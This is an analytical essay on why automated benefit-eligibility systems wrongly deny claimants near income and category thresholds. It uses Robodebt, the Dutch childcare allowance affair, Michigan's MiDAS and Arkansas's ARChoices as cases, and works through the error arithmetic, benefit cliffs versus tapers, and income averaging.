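# Why automated eligibility systems fail people near categorical thresholds

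## How eligibility decisions are made, and the four main cases

An automated eligibility system is software that determines, or helps an official determine, whether a person qualifies for a public benefit and how much they should receive. Governments use these systems for unemployment insurance, childcare support, home care and many other benefits that depend on a person's circumstances. The law behind a benefit nearly always sets thresholds at which entitlement changes, such as an income limit, a level of disability or a complete set of documents. Many of these are categorical thresholds, which put a person in one of a few distinct classes, such as eligible or ineligible. Putting a person in the wrong class can lead to a wrongful denial, which means refusing, cutting or later reclaiming support to which the person was entitled. Over the past two decades, agencies in Australia, the Netherlands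 and the US states of Michigan and Arkansas have faced public inquiries or lawsuits over actual or alleged wrongful denials.

### The steps of a decision

Ana, an invented claimant, works changing shifts in a warehouse and applies for a childcare benefit of 400 a month. Under the law, a parent qualifies if they work, pay a registered childcare provider, and have an income below 2,000 in the calendar month. The calendar month is the assessment period here, meaning the time over which the law measures income.

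The agency first collects facts. Ana fills in a form and uploads her childcare contract, and her employer sends payroll figures to the tax office, which passes them on. She earned 1,960 in March. The agency then records these facts in a database that has a single field for monthly income. The employer's file added a 50 refund of travel costs to her wage, so the field holds 2,010, although the refund does not count as income under the law. The software then applies the rule, which is to pay 400 if income is below 2,000 and the other two conditions hold. Because 2,010 is above the limit, it refuses the claim. Ana receives a notice that her income is too high, perhaps without the figure or its source. If she appeals, an official or a tribunal reviews the claim, and somebody may compare her payslip with the database field for the first time.

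The software compared the two numbers correctly, but a refund had been counted as income in the previous step. Nobody had a reason to look for that mistake until the appeal.

An agency can also go through these steps long after it has paid. It re-examines an old claim with new data, concludes that there was an overpayment (more money than the claimant was entitled to, whether because of the claimant's error, the agency's error or fraud) and demands the money back. Much of the harm in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan happened this way, to people who had usually already spent the money.

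### What thresholds are for

A legislature with a limited budget has to decide who gets priority, and a stated limit lets the treasury estimate the cost in advance. The limit also binds officials, so two parents with the same income should get the same answer whichever office handles their claims. That is hard to guarantee if each official judges need case by case. A computer can also check a figure against a limit instantly, while judging a family's whole situation takes an interview, and applicants often cannot wait long for money to pay the rent.

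None of this settles how sharply support should change at the line. Ana's benefit has a benefit cliff, a threshold at which a small change in circumstances removes a large amount of support at once. If her true income rises from 1,990 to 2,010, she gains 20 in wages and loses 400 in benefit. A taper reduces the benefit gradually instead. Suppose that the law paid the full 400 up to an income of 1,600 and took away half of every unit earned above that, so that for an income *y* between 1,600 and 2,400

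benefit = 400 − 0.5 × (*y* − 1,600).

At 1,990 Ana would receive 205, and at 2,010 she would receive 195. The same rise of 20 now costs her 10.

Tapers also have a drawback, which is that the agency needs accurate income figures for far more people. Under this taper, parents with incomes up to 2,400 receive some payment, and the amount depends on exact income for everyone between 1,600 and 2,400, a much larger group than those near 2,000. Some conditions cannot be tapered, such as whether a childcare provider is on the register.

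### Three ways of being borderline

A claimant is borderline if a small change in the recorded facts, the assessed category or the documents supplied would change the outcome. Ana is borderline in value because her income is just under a limit.

Other people are near a threshold in category because their condition fits two classes. For example, a man with multiple sclerosis may be able to wash himself on good days but not on bad ones. An assessor may record that he needs some help or that he needs full help, and more careful measurement will not settle which, since both descriptions are true of him. If the first class brings fewer hours of care than the second, the assessor's choice determines how much care he receives each week.

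A claimant who is near in procedure meets every substantive condition but is missing one document or has an unsigned contract. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists five criteria by which officials now judge whether the tax authority was biased against a parent. Two of them closely describe this position. One is that staff noticed missing information and did not ask for it, and the other is that they refused or reduced the benefit at the slightest irregularity.

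The words "recorded facts" in the definition matter because a claimant can be far from every limit in reality but close to one, or beyond it, in the agency's data. If Ana had earned only 900 in March while the field still held 2,010, she would have been clearly eligible, but the software would have refused her anyway.

### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

The simplest eligibility software applies fixed rules. Programmers translate the law, or an agency's reading of it, into code, and the same input always gives the same output. If a result is wrong, either the rule or the input was wrong, and someone with access to both can find out which.

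A statistical model, by contrast, is trained on past cases. Developers give a program thousands of old claims and the outcome of each, such as whether an investigator found an error, and the program adjusts numerical weights until its output fits those outcomes as closely as it can. The model then gives each new claim a risk score, which ranks it by how likely it is to contain an error or fraud. Someone still has to choose the score above which staff will check a claim, and that choice creates another threshold, which the benefit statute need not mention.

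Language models can process the documents in a claimant's file, such as a doctor's letter, a bank statement or a contract. They can also fill in the database fields, recommend an outcome and draft the notice, so they can be used in nearly every step of a claim like Ana's. Nobody can find the rule a model follows by reading its code, and a change of wording in the file may change its answer.

Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and the care assessment tool in Arkansas all ran fixed rules. In the Dutch affair, a learned risk model helped choose which claims to check, and staff applied a rigid law by hand. None of the four cases involved a language model.

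### The four cases

**Robodebt (Australia).** Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of income support going back to the financial year 2010–11. It began as a pilot in 2015 and ran until late 2019. Where a person's reported income differed from the tax office's figure and nobody had explained the difference, the benefit agency calculated debts by income averaging, which spreads the year's total evenly over shorter periods. Hundreds of thousands of people were wrongly accused of owing money, according to SBS, an Australian broadcaster. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging. The facts come chiefly from a royal commission, an inquiry with power to compel witnesses. Its July 2023 report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concluded that averaging as the scheme used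 it neither gave accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act 1991. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some of them only in principle.

**The childcare benefits affair (Netherlands).** From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority stopped the childcare allowance of tens of thousands of parents over small faults or missing papers and demanded earlier payments back, in many cases in full. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, after a first parliamentary inquiry had established what happened. A second inquiry, which reported in February 2024, examined how it could have happened. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* sets out the second inquiry's findings: cabinet and parliament fell short, the agencies acted unlawfully, the courts failed to protect people, and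 the state treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters. The committee's chair, Michiel van Nispen, spoke of letters that demanded €125,000 within a short time. By the end of 2025, the recovery organisation had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, a number that is now in dispute.

**MiDAS (Michigan).** Michigan's unemployment insurance agency came out of the 2008 recession deep in debt to the federal government, and the state's Auditor General found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private vendors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which would check eligibility and detect fraud. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Carr also gives an error rate of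 93 per cent but doesn't say which cases it covers, so the figure is hard to use. Lawyers for the accused found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. By then many people had lost wages, tax refunds or homes. The state changed the system in 2015 and later repaid lost benefits. In January 2024 the Court of Claims approved a settlement of US$20 million for further damage, which covers about 3,000 people, fewer than one in ten of those accused. Carr cites a Bloomberg Law headline that blamed "faulty AI", although MiDAS was a set of programmed checks.

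**ARChoices (Arkansas).** ARChoices is a programme under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, that pays for care at home for frail older people and adults with physical disabilities. According to the state's Department of Human Services (DHS), from January 2016 it set each person's hours of care using Resource Utilization Groups, a scoring method that sorted people into tiers based on their answers to an assessment. Seven beneficiaries sued in January 2017. In February the court temporarily stopped the department from reassessing those seven and cutting their hours. In May 2018 it barred the method for everyone in the state until the department had adopted it properly, finding that the public notice of the new rule had not explained the nature and significance of the change. This finding leaves open whether the scores themselves were right. The department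 appealed. Its account doesn't say how many people lost hours.

### What the governments have paid since

Compensation is still under way in Australia and the Netherlands. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* values the 2020 Robodebt settlement at more than A$1.8 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the payments that group members received in 2022 at only about A$112 million, so most of the settlement must have been refunded and cancelled debt. Their lawyers appealed in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay A$475 million more. Administration of up to A$60 million and legal costs of A$13.5 million bring the total to as much as A$548.5 million. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian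 history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, which would mean an average of A$3,800 each if all of them qualify. The administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who ask for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

This settlement also has thresholds. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), a person who failed to register by 6 March 2026 could claim nothing, though late registration was eventually allowed until 15 May. The payments might also have counted as income and reduced some recipients' current benefits. Ministers promised legislation to prevent this in the Australian Government's September 2026 release, *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

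The Dutch sums are much larger. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the ministry's answers in the lower house's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). A little over €1.7 billion of that was basic compensation to parents. Debt relief, further damages, municipal help and the operation itself also come out of the budget, which is now approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* (October 2026). That same month, the responsible state secretary, Sandra Palmen, repeated to parliament in the government's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026) that the target of offering every entitled parent a final settlement by the end of 2027 was under pressure. There have been delays throughout the operation. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered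 the recovery organisation 17,937 times to decide within a set period, and it had missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases.

Recognition as a victim works like a benefit cliff in reverse. Under the formula in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a recognised parent gets a quarter of the amount they lost, plus €500 for each half-year the trouble lasted, with a minimum of €30,000. A hypothetical parent who lost €10,000 and had ten years of trouble would get €12,500 (€2,500 plus €10,000) before the minimum raised it to €30,000. A parent whom officials do not recognise gets none of this compensation. About 60 per cent of recognised parents received exactly the minimum, and the average was about €40,400.

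So a great deal depends on a yes-or-no decision that officials have often found hard to make. Of the roughly 69,600 parents who applied, 14,805 failed a quick first test but won recognition in the full assessment, about a third of all recognised victims. The ministry may also have recognised some parents wrongly. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relayed a report by the newspaper NRC, based on seven people close to the assessments, that put the number at 20,000 or more. Palmen called that account incorrect and incomplete. She told parliament that the mailing records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how a parent replied, so only a complete reassessment, with each parent's own story, could settle the matter. She has refused to order one, and parents who have received the money will keep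 it.

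## Why small errors matter most near a threshold

Ana was refused because a travel refund of 50 was counted as income in a month when she earned 1,960. The same mistake would not have changed the decision for a parent who earned 900 or 3,000. An error is more likely to change a decision the closer the claimant's true income is to the limit, and a short calculation shows how steeply this risk rises.

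### The chance of landing on the wrong side

Write *x* for a claimant's true income and *c* for the limit. Suppose that the agency's figure equals *x* plus a random error, and that these errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation *s*, so that about two thirds of them are smaller than *s*. A parent below the limit then lands on the wrong side only if the error is positive and at least as large as the gap between *x* and *c*. For a parent above the limit, the error has to be negative and just as large. The bell curve is symmetrical, so one formula covers both cases:

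chance of the wrong side = Φ(−|*x* − *c*| / *s*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of *z*. Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, used the same area to predict how many exam candidates a pass mark would misclassify.

With Ana's limit of 2,000 and an invented *s* of 50, a parent with a true income of 1,990 has a 42 per cent chance of a wrongful denial. The chance falls to 16 per cent at 1,950 and 0.1 per cent at 1,850. Better records narrow the range of incomes at high risk but don't eliminate it. If *s* fell to 5, the chance at 1,990 would drop to 2 per cent, but a parent at 1,998 would still face a 34 per cent chance. Exactly at the limit, the chance is 50 per cent whatever the value of *s*.

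Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires that sort patients into treatment and no treatment. In *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales*, Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007) let the user choose a certainty level. At 90 per cent, for example, a person should be classified correctly in at least 90 of 100 imagined repetitions of the test. Their "unreliability interval" is the range of scores around the cut where the test falls short of the chosen level. In the income example, it runs from 1,936 to 2,064. An agency could use such an interval as a referral band, within which the system may not decide alone. In the paper's simulations, questionnaires of up to 15 items classified at most half of a group consistently, and tests of 20 or 40 items did much better.

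### Accurate overall, close to chance at the line

The formula also gives the error rate for everyone together. Let *f* be the density of claimants near the limit, meaning the share of all claimants per unit of income, and assume that it is roughly constant over a few multiples of *s*. Adding up each claimant's chance of error means multiplying *f* by the area under the curve Φ(−|*x* − *c*| / *s*). On each side of the limit that area is *s* / √(2π), or about 0.4 × *s*, so

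overall error rate ≈ 0.8 × *s* × *f*

Suppose 5 per cent of claimants fall in each band of 100 near the limit, so that *f* is 0.0005. The error rate is then 0.8 × 50 × 0.0005, or 2 per cent, and the agency can truthfully describe its system as 98 per cent accurate.

Out of 10,000 claimants, 200 get the wrong decision. About half of these errors are wrongful denials, and the rest are payments to people over the limit. Some 158 of the errors affect the 500 people whose true income is within 50 of the limit, nearly a third of that group. The other 9,500 claimants have about 42 errors. Among the 100 people within 10 of the limit, 46 get the wrong decision, almost as many as if the decisions were random.

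Overall accuracy also depends on who applies. If only 1 per cent of claimants fell in each band of 100 near the limit, the same software with the same data would be 99.6 per cent accurate, but the parent at 1,990 would still have a 42 per cent chance of refusal. A vendor's accuracy figure from one region, or from a test set full of easy cases, is therefore a poor guide to accuracy for borderline claimants in another region.

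Rudner found a milder version of this gap in a simulated exam with 50 questions, high reliability and a pass mark near the 40th percentile. The exam classified 88.5 per cent of candidates correctly, but it failed 8.5 per cent of those who deserved to pass and passed 15.8 per cent of those who deserved to fail. Adding ten questions pitched at the pass mark reduced wrongful fails from 5.0 to 3.6 per cent of all candidates. A lower pass mark reduced them further, to 2.7 per cent, but nearly a quarter of the candidates who deserved to fail then passed. Rudner calls it misguided to lower the mark as an allowance for measurement error, because errors push scores up as often as down. Rudner is right about how often each error occurs, but leaves out how much harm each does. If refusing an eligible family does more harm than paying an ineligible one, an agency has a reason to favour payment near the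 threshold even when errors in both directions are equally common.

### Twelve tests a year

Many benefit programmes test income every month. A parent who earns 1,950 every month faces a 16 per cent risk of wrongful denial each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of twelve correct decisions in a row is about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one wrongful denial during the year is about 87 per cent. For a parent who earns 1,900, the monthly risk is only 2.3 per cent, but the risk over the year is 24 per cent.

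Retaking an exam protects a deserving candidate because one pass is enough. Rudner's deserving candidate has less than one chance in a thousand of failing three independent attempts. Repeated eligibility checks instead raise a claimant's risk of being wrongly rejected, because the claimant has to pass every time.

The harm to a family depends on whether errors are independent from month to month. If the same error recurs all year because nobody corrects the record, the parent at 1,950 has an 84 per cent chance of losing no payments and a 16 per cent chance of losing all twelve. The expected number of lost payments is a little under two whether or not the errors are independent, but a family can perhaps borrow to get through two scattered months, and probably not twelve in a row.

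### What an error costs on a cliff and on a taper

Under Ana's benefit cliff, each wrongful denial costs 400. The parent at 1,950 loses a little over 60 a month on average, and the parent at 1,990 loses about 168. Under the taper between 1,600 and 2,400, an error of 50 changes the payment by 25. When an error causes an underpayment, the average shortfall is about 20.

Total underpayment is the same under both designs. Suppose the density of 5 per cent per 100 holds across the whole range. Among 10,000 claimants, the cliff underpays 100 people by 400 each, or 40,000 a month. The taper has 4,000 people in its range and underpays half of them by an average of 20, which is also 40,000. When claimants are spread evenly, the amount they lose as a group to upward errors depends on how far the benefit falls in total, not on how steeply it falls.

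So the argument for a taper has to rest on how the loss is distributed. About 20 is lost by each of 2,000 people under the taper, instead of 400 by each of 100 people under the cliff. That is a good argument if losing 400 means missing the rent and losing 20 does not. The taper also makes errors in the claimant's favour less dangerous. If the agency records a true income of 2,010 as 1,990 and corrects it later, the parent must repay 400 under the cliff but only 10 under the taper.

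### Errors that push everyone the same way

The errors so far have been random, pushing some claimants over the limit and others back under it. A systematic error pushes a whole group in one direction. Suppose every employer's file included a travel refund of 50, as Ana's did, on top of the random error. The table shows the chance that an eligible parent is wrongly denied (invented figures, with *c* = 2,000 and *s* = 50).

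| True income | One month, random error only | At least once in 12 months, random error only | One month, random error plus the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,990 | 42% | 99.9% | 79% |
| 1,950 | 16% | 87% | 50% |
| 1,900 | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| 1,850 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Wrongful denials rise from 100 to about 270 per 10,000 claimants, while payments to people over the limit fall from 100 to about 20. Overall accuracy drops only from 98 to 97 per cent, and a manager who watched spending might even see an improvement.

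Repeated checks also help less with this sort of error. An agency can reduce random error by averaging several independent readings of the same income, but if every reading comes from the same payroll feed, they will all include the refund.

Non-random errors do the most damage when the eligibility threshold is a fixed amount. *A very poor means test?*, published by CERDI, a French centre for development economics, examined such errors in the household consumption data that governments use to decide who counts as poor. With the usual poverty line of $1.25 a day, the errors made wrong classifications 10 to 34 per cent more frequent. The effect was small when the programme aimed at a fixed share of households, such as the poorest 30 per cent, because the errors hardly changed households' ranking. Most benefit law uses fixed amounts, so it lacks this protection.

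Some errors are too large for the bell curve to describe. If the agency attaches another person's wages to a claim, or measures income over the wrong period, as Robodebt did by averaging, the recorded figure can be wrong by thousands, and being far from the limit no longer protects anyone. With an *s* of 50, a parent who earns 900 would almost never be refused. But if one monthly record in a hundred held the wages of somebody over the limit, that parent would face a 1 per cent risk of refusal each month, or 11 per cent over a year if the mix-ups were independent.

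### The borderline zone under human examiners

People who judge claims by hand also have a zone of doubt, which economists have measured in one large US programme. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) studied Social Security Disability Insurance, which supports insured workers whose impairment prevents substantial paid work. State offices mostly gave each new application to the next available examiner, so strict and lenient examiners in the same office received similar cases. The data covered 2.2 million applications decided in 2005 and 2006 by roughly 8,700 examiners. For each applicant, the researchers calculated the share of the examiner's other cases that ended in an award. An applicant whose examiner had an award rate 10 percentage points higher was 2.3 percentage points more likely to end up with the benefit, even after appeals and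 new applications.

Examiners' award rates ranged from 2 to 100 per cent. Multiplying this range by the slope of 0.23 gives the paper's main estimate of the zone. It contains 23 per cent of applicants, whose final outcome could depend on which examiner first handled their file. Another 57 per cent would have received the benefit under any examiner, and 20 per cent under none. Before appeals, the decision depended on the examiner for 60 per cent of applicants. Applicants in the zone were disproportionately young, with low past earnings or a mental impairment.

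The 23 per cent estimate depends on a few extreme examiners. Without the strictest and the most lenient 1 per cent, award rates run from 17 to 64 per cent and the estimate falls to 11 per cent. Most examiners are close to their office's average, and if an average examiner had handled every case, only about 2 per cent of outcomes would have changed. The 2 per cent figure is a better guide to how often the choice of examiner actually decided a case, while the range from 11 to 23 per cent is a better guide to how many files would support either decision. Maestas and colleagues point out that a decision another examiner would have made differently is not necessarily incorrect.

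Software that applied a single standard would remove this element of chance by always giving the same file the same decision. Whether claimants gained would depend on the standard. On these estimates, a program as strict as the strictest examiner would leave all of the 23 per cent without the benefit, even after appeals. For applicants, disagreement among examiners is a random error, and replacing the examiners with one program can make that error systematic.

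### When the agency has to estimate income

The zone is wider still where nobody can observe income directly. Many poorer countries use a proxy means test, which predicts a household's consumption from traits that officials can check, such as family size and housing quality. *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) assessed several versions with data from nine African countries. The standard versions helped to filter out households that were not poor, but they also excluded many poor ones. Statistical methods that concentrate on the poor end of the distribution generally did better. In an earlier summary published by the IMF (2017), the researchers reported that in most of the countries the test could at least halve the share of non-poor households wrongly let in. They also noted a complaint that similar households get very different treatment because of a score nobody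 can explain to them.

Both findings are unsurprising given the formula. Here *s* is the error of a prediction, which is much larger than the error in a payroll file. If *s* in the invented example rose from 50 to 200, the overall error rate would rise from 2 to 8 per cent, and the chance of refusal for the parent at 1,850 would rise from almost zero to 23 per cent.

A government can also move the threshold to where fewer needy people are close to it. South Africa's social grants, which use a simple means test to screen out the better-off, reach over 70 per cent of children and older people. A report from the Church of Sweden found that the old age grant missed 8 per cent of the people it was meant for and the child grant missed 13 per cent, much smaller shares than programmes aimed at the very poorest missed. Simpler applications may explain some of that difference, and the wider coverage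 costs more.

### Whether the line should be sharp at all

A legislature could avoid income limits by telling officials to support families "in need". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, would call that a standard, a law whose content an official supplies after people have acted, whereas the lawmaker supplies the content of a rule in advance. He argues that a rule typically costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time somebody has to interpret or apply it, so rules tend to cost less overall where the same question comes up very often. Benefit agencies answer the same few questions millions of times. People can also plan around a rule more easily. For example, Ana can work out whether an extra shift will lose her 400.

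Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, thinks that people often overstate how much certainty and predictability justify rules, and puts more weight on how rules limit officials' power. A police officer enforcing a limit of 55 miles per hour measures a car's speed, whereas one told only to "ensure safe driving" also decides which speeds are unlawful and which drivers to excuse. A sharp rule limits favouritism among claimants in the same way. The US disability test depends on whether a person can do substantial work, which leaves far more to judgement than an income limit does, and the spread among examiners gives some idea of how much the outcome can depend on who decides. But predictability is weakest near the threshold, where Ana needs it. She knows what she earned but not what the database field will hold, and at 1,990 that figure decides whether she is eligible.

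The main objection to sharp rules is that they produce wrong results even when every fact is right. Schauer's example is the minimum driving age of sixteen, which exists because only responsible people should drive. It keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road (over-inclusion, since the ban covers people it need not) and lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds drive (under-inclusion). Schauer argues that such errors are part of having a rule at all, because an official who sets the rule aside whenever following it would not serve its purpose is treating it as a rule of thumb. In *United States v. Locke*, the plaintiffs filed on December 31 under a statute that required filing "before December 31", and the Supreme Court held them to the text even though the drafting was obviously a mistake.

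Kaplow's analysis suggests a partial answer, because it separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be as complex as its drafters like. A taper is a rule, and so is an income limit that rises with rent or with the number of children. Software can do the extra arithmetic with almost no extra work, which strengthens the case for detailed rules, but it helps less with collecting the extra facts. The agency has to obtain each claimant's rent and will sometimes record it wrongly, and a claimant who is far from the income limit may now be close to a rent limit.

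Another way to soften the line is to give the rule presumptive force, as Schauer says American judges do. They follow a rule unless there is a very strong reason not to. They do not search for such reasons in every case, since that would amount to having no rule, but they take a quick look and sometimes see something too glaring to ignore. A hardship clause works in a similar way, by letting an official depart from a rule when its result would be unreasonably harsh. But somebody has to look at the case. A clerk with Ana's payslip on the desk might notice the travel refund, while a program that receives only one income figure and one limit has no information about it. Under full automation, a rule intended in law as a strong presumption therefore becomes absolute.

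## Income data that do not match the legal test

An agency can hold an accurate income figure and still reach the wrong decision, because the figure covers a different period from the one in the legal test. In Australia, the benefit a person receives for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight. The tax office figures used under Robodebt usually covered a whole year, and an annual total does not show how much a person earned in a particular fortnight.

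### From a year's pay to a debt

Deanna Amato, a former student, sued the Australian government in 2019 over a Robodebt demand. The parties' *Statement of Agreed Facts* (Federal Court of Australia, 2019) describes how the scheme worked from February 2017. The benefit agency obtained tax office records of what each employer had paid a person in a past financial year (July to June). It multiplied the total by the share of the year in which the person had received benefits, so for someone who had received them for three months, it used 25 per cent of the total. If the result differed from the income the person had reported, the agency sent a letter.

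When a letter was delivered but the person did not reply within 28 days, a compliance officer took over. The officer averaged the tax office's income total over the employment period, replaced the income the person had reported with that average, and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight. The debt was the difference between what the agency had paid and what the recalculation allowed.

The agency already had figures for the right period because claimants had reported their income every fortnight. But its instructions barred officers from using those reports in the final calculation unless they could verify them in a conversation with the claimant. The reports might have been false, but the agency replaced them with figures that came from a more reliable source and covered a different period.

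An invented benefit gives an idea of how large the resulting error can be. It pays 500 a fortnight. The first 100 of income is free, and each dollar above that reduces the payment by 50 cents. For a fortnightly income *y* between 100 and 1,100,

payment = 500 − 0.5 × (*y* − 100)

and from 1,100 upward the payment is zero. Leo earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and has no income for the other 13. He claims only while he is unemployed, truthfully reports no income, and correctly receives 13 payments of 500, or 6,500. Later the agency sees annual earnings of 26,000 and assigns 1,000 to every fortnight. At that income the payment would be 50, so Leo's entitlement for the 13 fortnights drops to 650, and the agency demands the other 5,850.

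Leo earned far too much for the benefit in half the year and nothing in the other half, so he was never near the cutoff. Averaging put his income at 1,000 a fortnight, just below the level at which the payment runs out. If he had really earned a steady 1,000 a fortnight and hidden it, the demand for 5,850 would have been correct, and the tax office would have recorded the same total of 26,000.

### Which way the error goes

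Averaging can also help a claimant. Suppose three people stay on the invented benefit all year, each with an income that alternates between two amounts.

| Fortnightly incomes | Correct payment, on average | Payment on averaged income | Effect of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 200 | 475 | 500 | Overstates entitlement by 25 |
| 400 and 800 | 250 | 250 | None |
| 600 and 1,600 | 125 | 0 | Understates entitlement by 125 |

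The person with 0 and 200 has incomes on both sides of the free amount. In the fortnight without income, the free 100 goes unused. Averaging transfers it to the other fortnight, where it saves 50 in benefit, or 25 for each fortnight of the pair. The person with 600 and 1,600 has incomes on both sides of 1,100, where the benefit runs out. In the better fortnight, the last 500 of income costs nothing, because the payment cannot fall below zero. Averaging moves that 500 into the poorer fortnight, where each dollar costs 50 cents. Between 100 and 1,100 the payment falls in a straight line, so a gain in one fortnight cancels a loss in the other. (Mathematicians will recognise Jensen's inequality.)

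If incomes fall on both sides of both points, the two effects work in opposite directions. Over the whole year, Leo's correct payment averages 250 a fortnight, but income averaging gives 50, so the effect at 1,100 is much stronger for him.

The table assumes that the person claims all year. For someone who claims for only part of it, averaging also brings in wages from outside the claim. Suppose a person earns 800 a fortnight for half the year without claiming, then earns 400 a fortnight and claims for the other half. The correct payment is 350, but on an averaged income of 600 it would be 250, so the agency finds a false debt of 100 for every fortnight of the claim. This happens even though both incomes are on the straight part of the line, where averaging does no harm to somebody who claims all year. The direction of the error depends on whether the person earned more off the benefit than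 on it. Most people presumably do, since finding more work is a common reason to leave a benefit, so averaging will tend to produce debts for part-year claimants.

### How few recipients had steady earnings

Averaging a year's income gives the correct figure for every fortnight only if a person earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, used government data from 2010–11 to 2018–19 to calculate for the royal commission how many benefit recipients did. He reported in an article on Austaxpolicy that, among people on youth payments who had income, fewer than 3 per cent had a stable income over the financial year. The share was around 5 per cent for Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, and for Austudy, which supports students aged 25 or older. For parenting payments it was between 5 and 10 per cent.

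The variations were also large. Among most of the people whose income varied, more than 90 per cent had periods when it differed from their average by more than $100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by more than $200. Under the invented benefit, a gap of 200 can change a fortnight's payment by 100.

Many recipients were in Leo's position. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point during that year. Whiteford singles out students, because the Australian academic year begins in the middle of the tax year. A student who gives up a full-time job to enrol has an annual income figure that covers half a year of work and half a year of study.

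These figures show that averaging almost certainly gave the wrong fortnightly income for nearly everyone who had earnings. They do not show what share of the debts were false, because some variation in income leaves the total entitlement unchanged, as for the person with 400 and 800, and some people had under-reported their income.

Government policy had encouraged this irregular work. By Whiteford's count, parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to get recipients to take part-time and casual jobs, for example through credits that let them keep more of their benefit when they found some work. In ANU Reporter he recalls warning about averaging in 2017 and thinking at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that".

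### Amato's debt

Amato told the royal commission that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the 2011–12 tax year and then stopped working to study. She received Austudy from 4 April to 26 June 2012. The tax office's record showed $24,811 from one employer over the year. The agency divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight, and concluded in 2018 that it had overpaid her by $2,924.28. It demanded $3,215.38, including a penalty.

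It had paid her only $2,882.20 for those months. The alleged overpayment was larger than the benefit because the officer had also counted a fortnight for which she had received no benefit. In September 2018 the government took her whole tax refund, $1,709.87, towards the debt.

A month after Amato sued, the agency used its legal powers to ask her former employer and her bank for records. The employer replied after seven days and the bank after fourteen. Using her actual fortnightly income, the agency found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $3.81 in the next. It had also failed to pay her $482.83 for the fortnight before 4 April. It still decided that she owed $1.48, and waived that debt without offsetting it against the much larger underpayments.

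An agency that averages income can create a false debt if it doesn't offset apparent underpayments against apparent overpayments. The claimant whose income alternates between 400 and 800 has no net overpayment over the year, but averaging makes each of the 13 lower-income fortnights look overpaid by 100. An agency that counted only those fortnights would demand 1,300 from someone who had reported every dollar.

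The government conceded shortly before the hearing. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019), the Federal Court ordered on 27 November 2019, with both sides' agreement, that the decision to raise the debt was wrong. The concession also covered the 10 per cent penalty and the seizure of the tax refund, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. Under the order, the averaged figure was not enough to establish a debt of the alleged amount.

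The class action settlement brought a more general ruling. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court declared such debts invalid where the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the agency had relied solely on averaged tax data to assume that a person earned more than they reported. The declaration does not apply if there was other evidence for the assumption, such as signs that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. A fixed salary would presumably show this. Murphy found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each, and had recovered about $751 million.

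### Quarterly wages in Michigan

Michigan's MiDAS averaged income over three months, while Robodebt averaged it over a year. The fullest description comes from a complaint by five claimants, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* when it decided whether their lawsuit could continue. They alleged that the software spread a person's total income for a quarter over every week of that quarter, even if the person had truthfully reported no income in some of those weeks. The complaint called this "income-spreading". If the claimant's file and the employer's record then disagreed, the system flagged the claimant for possible misrepresentation.

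Suppose a worker earns 1,300 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and claims a benefit of 300 a week for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Spreading the 7,800 in wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks gives 600 a week, so the claimant seems to have concealed seven weeks of work. If an income of 600 a week rules out the benefit, the agency reclaims all 2,100 in benefits. According to the complaint, the penalty for fraud was four times the amount reclaimed, which would add 8,400.

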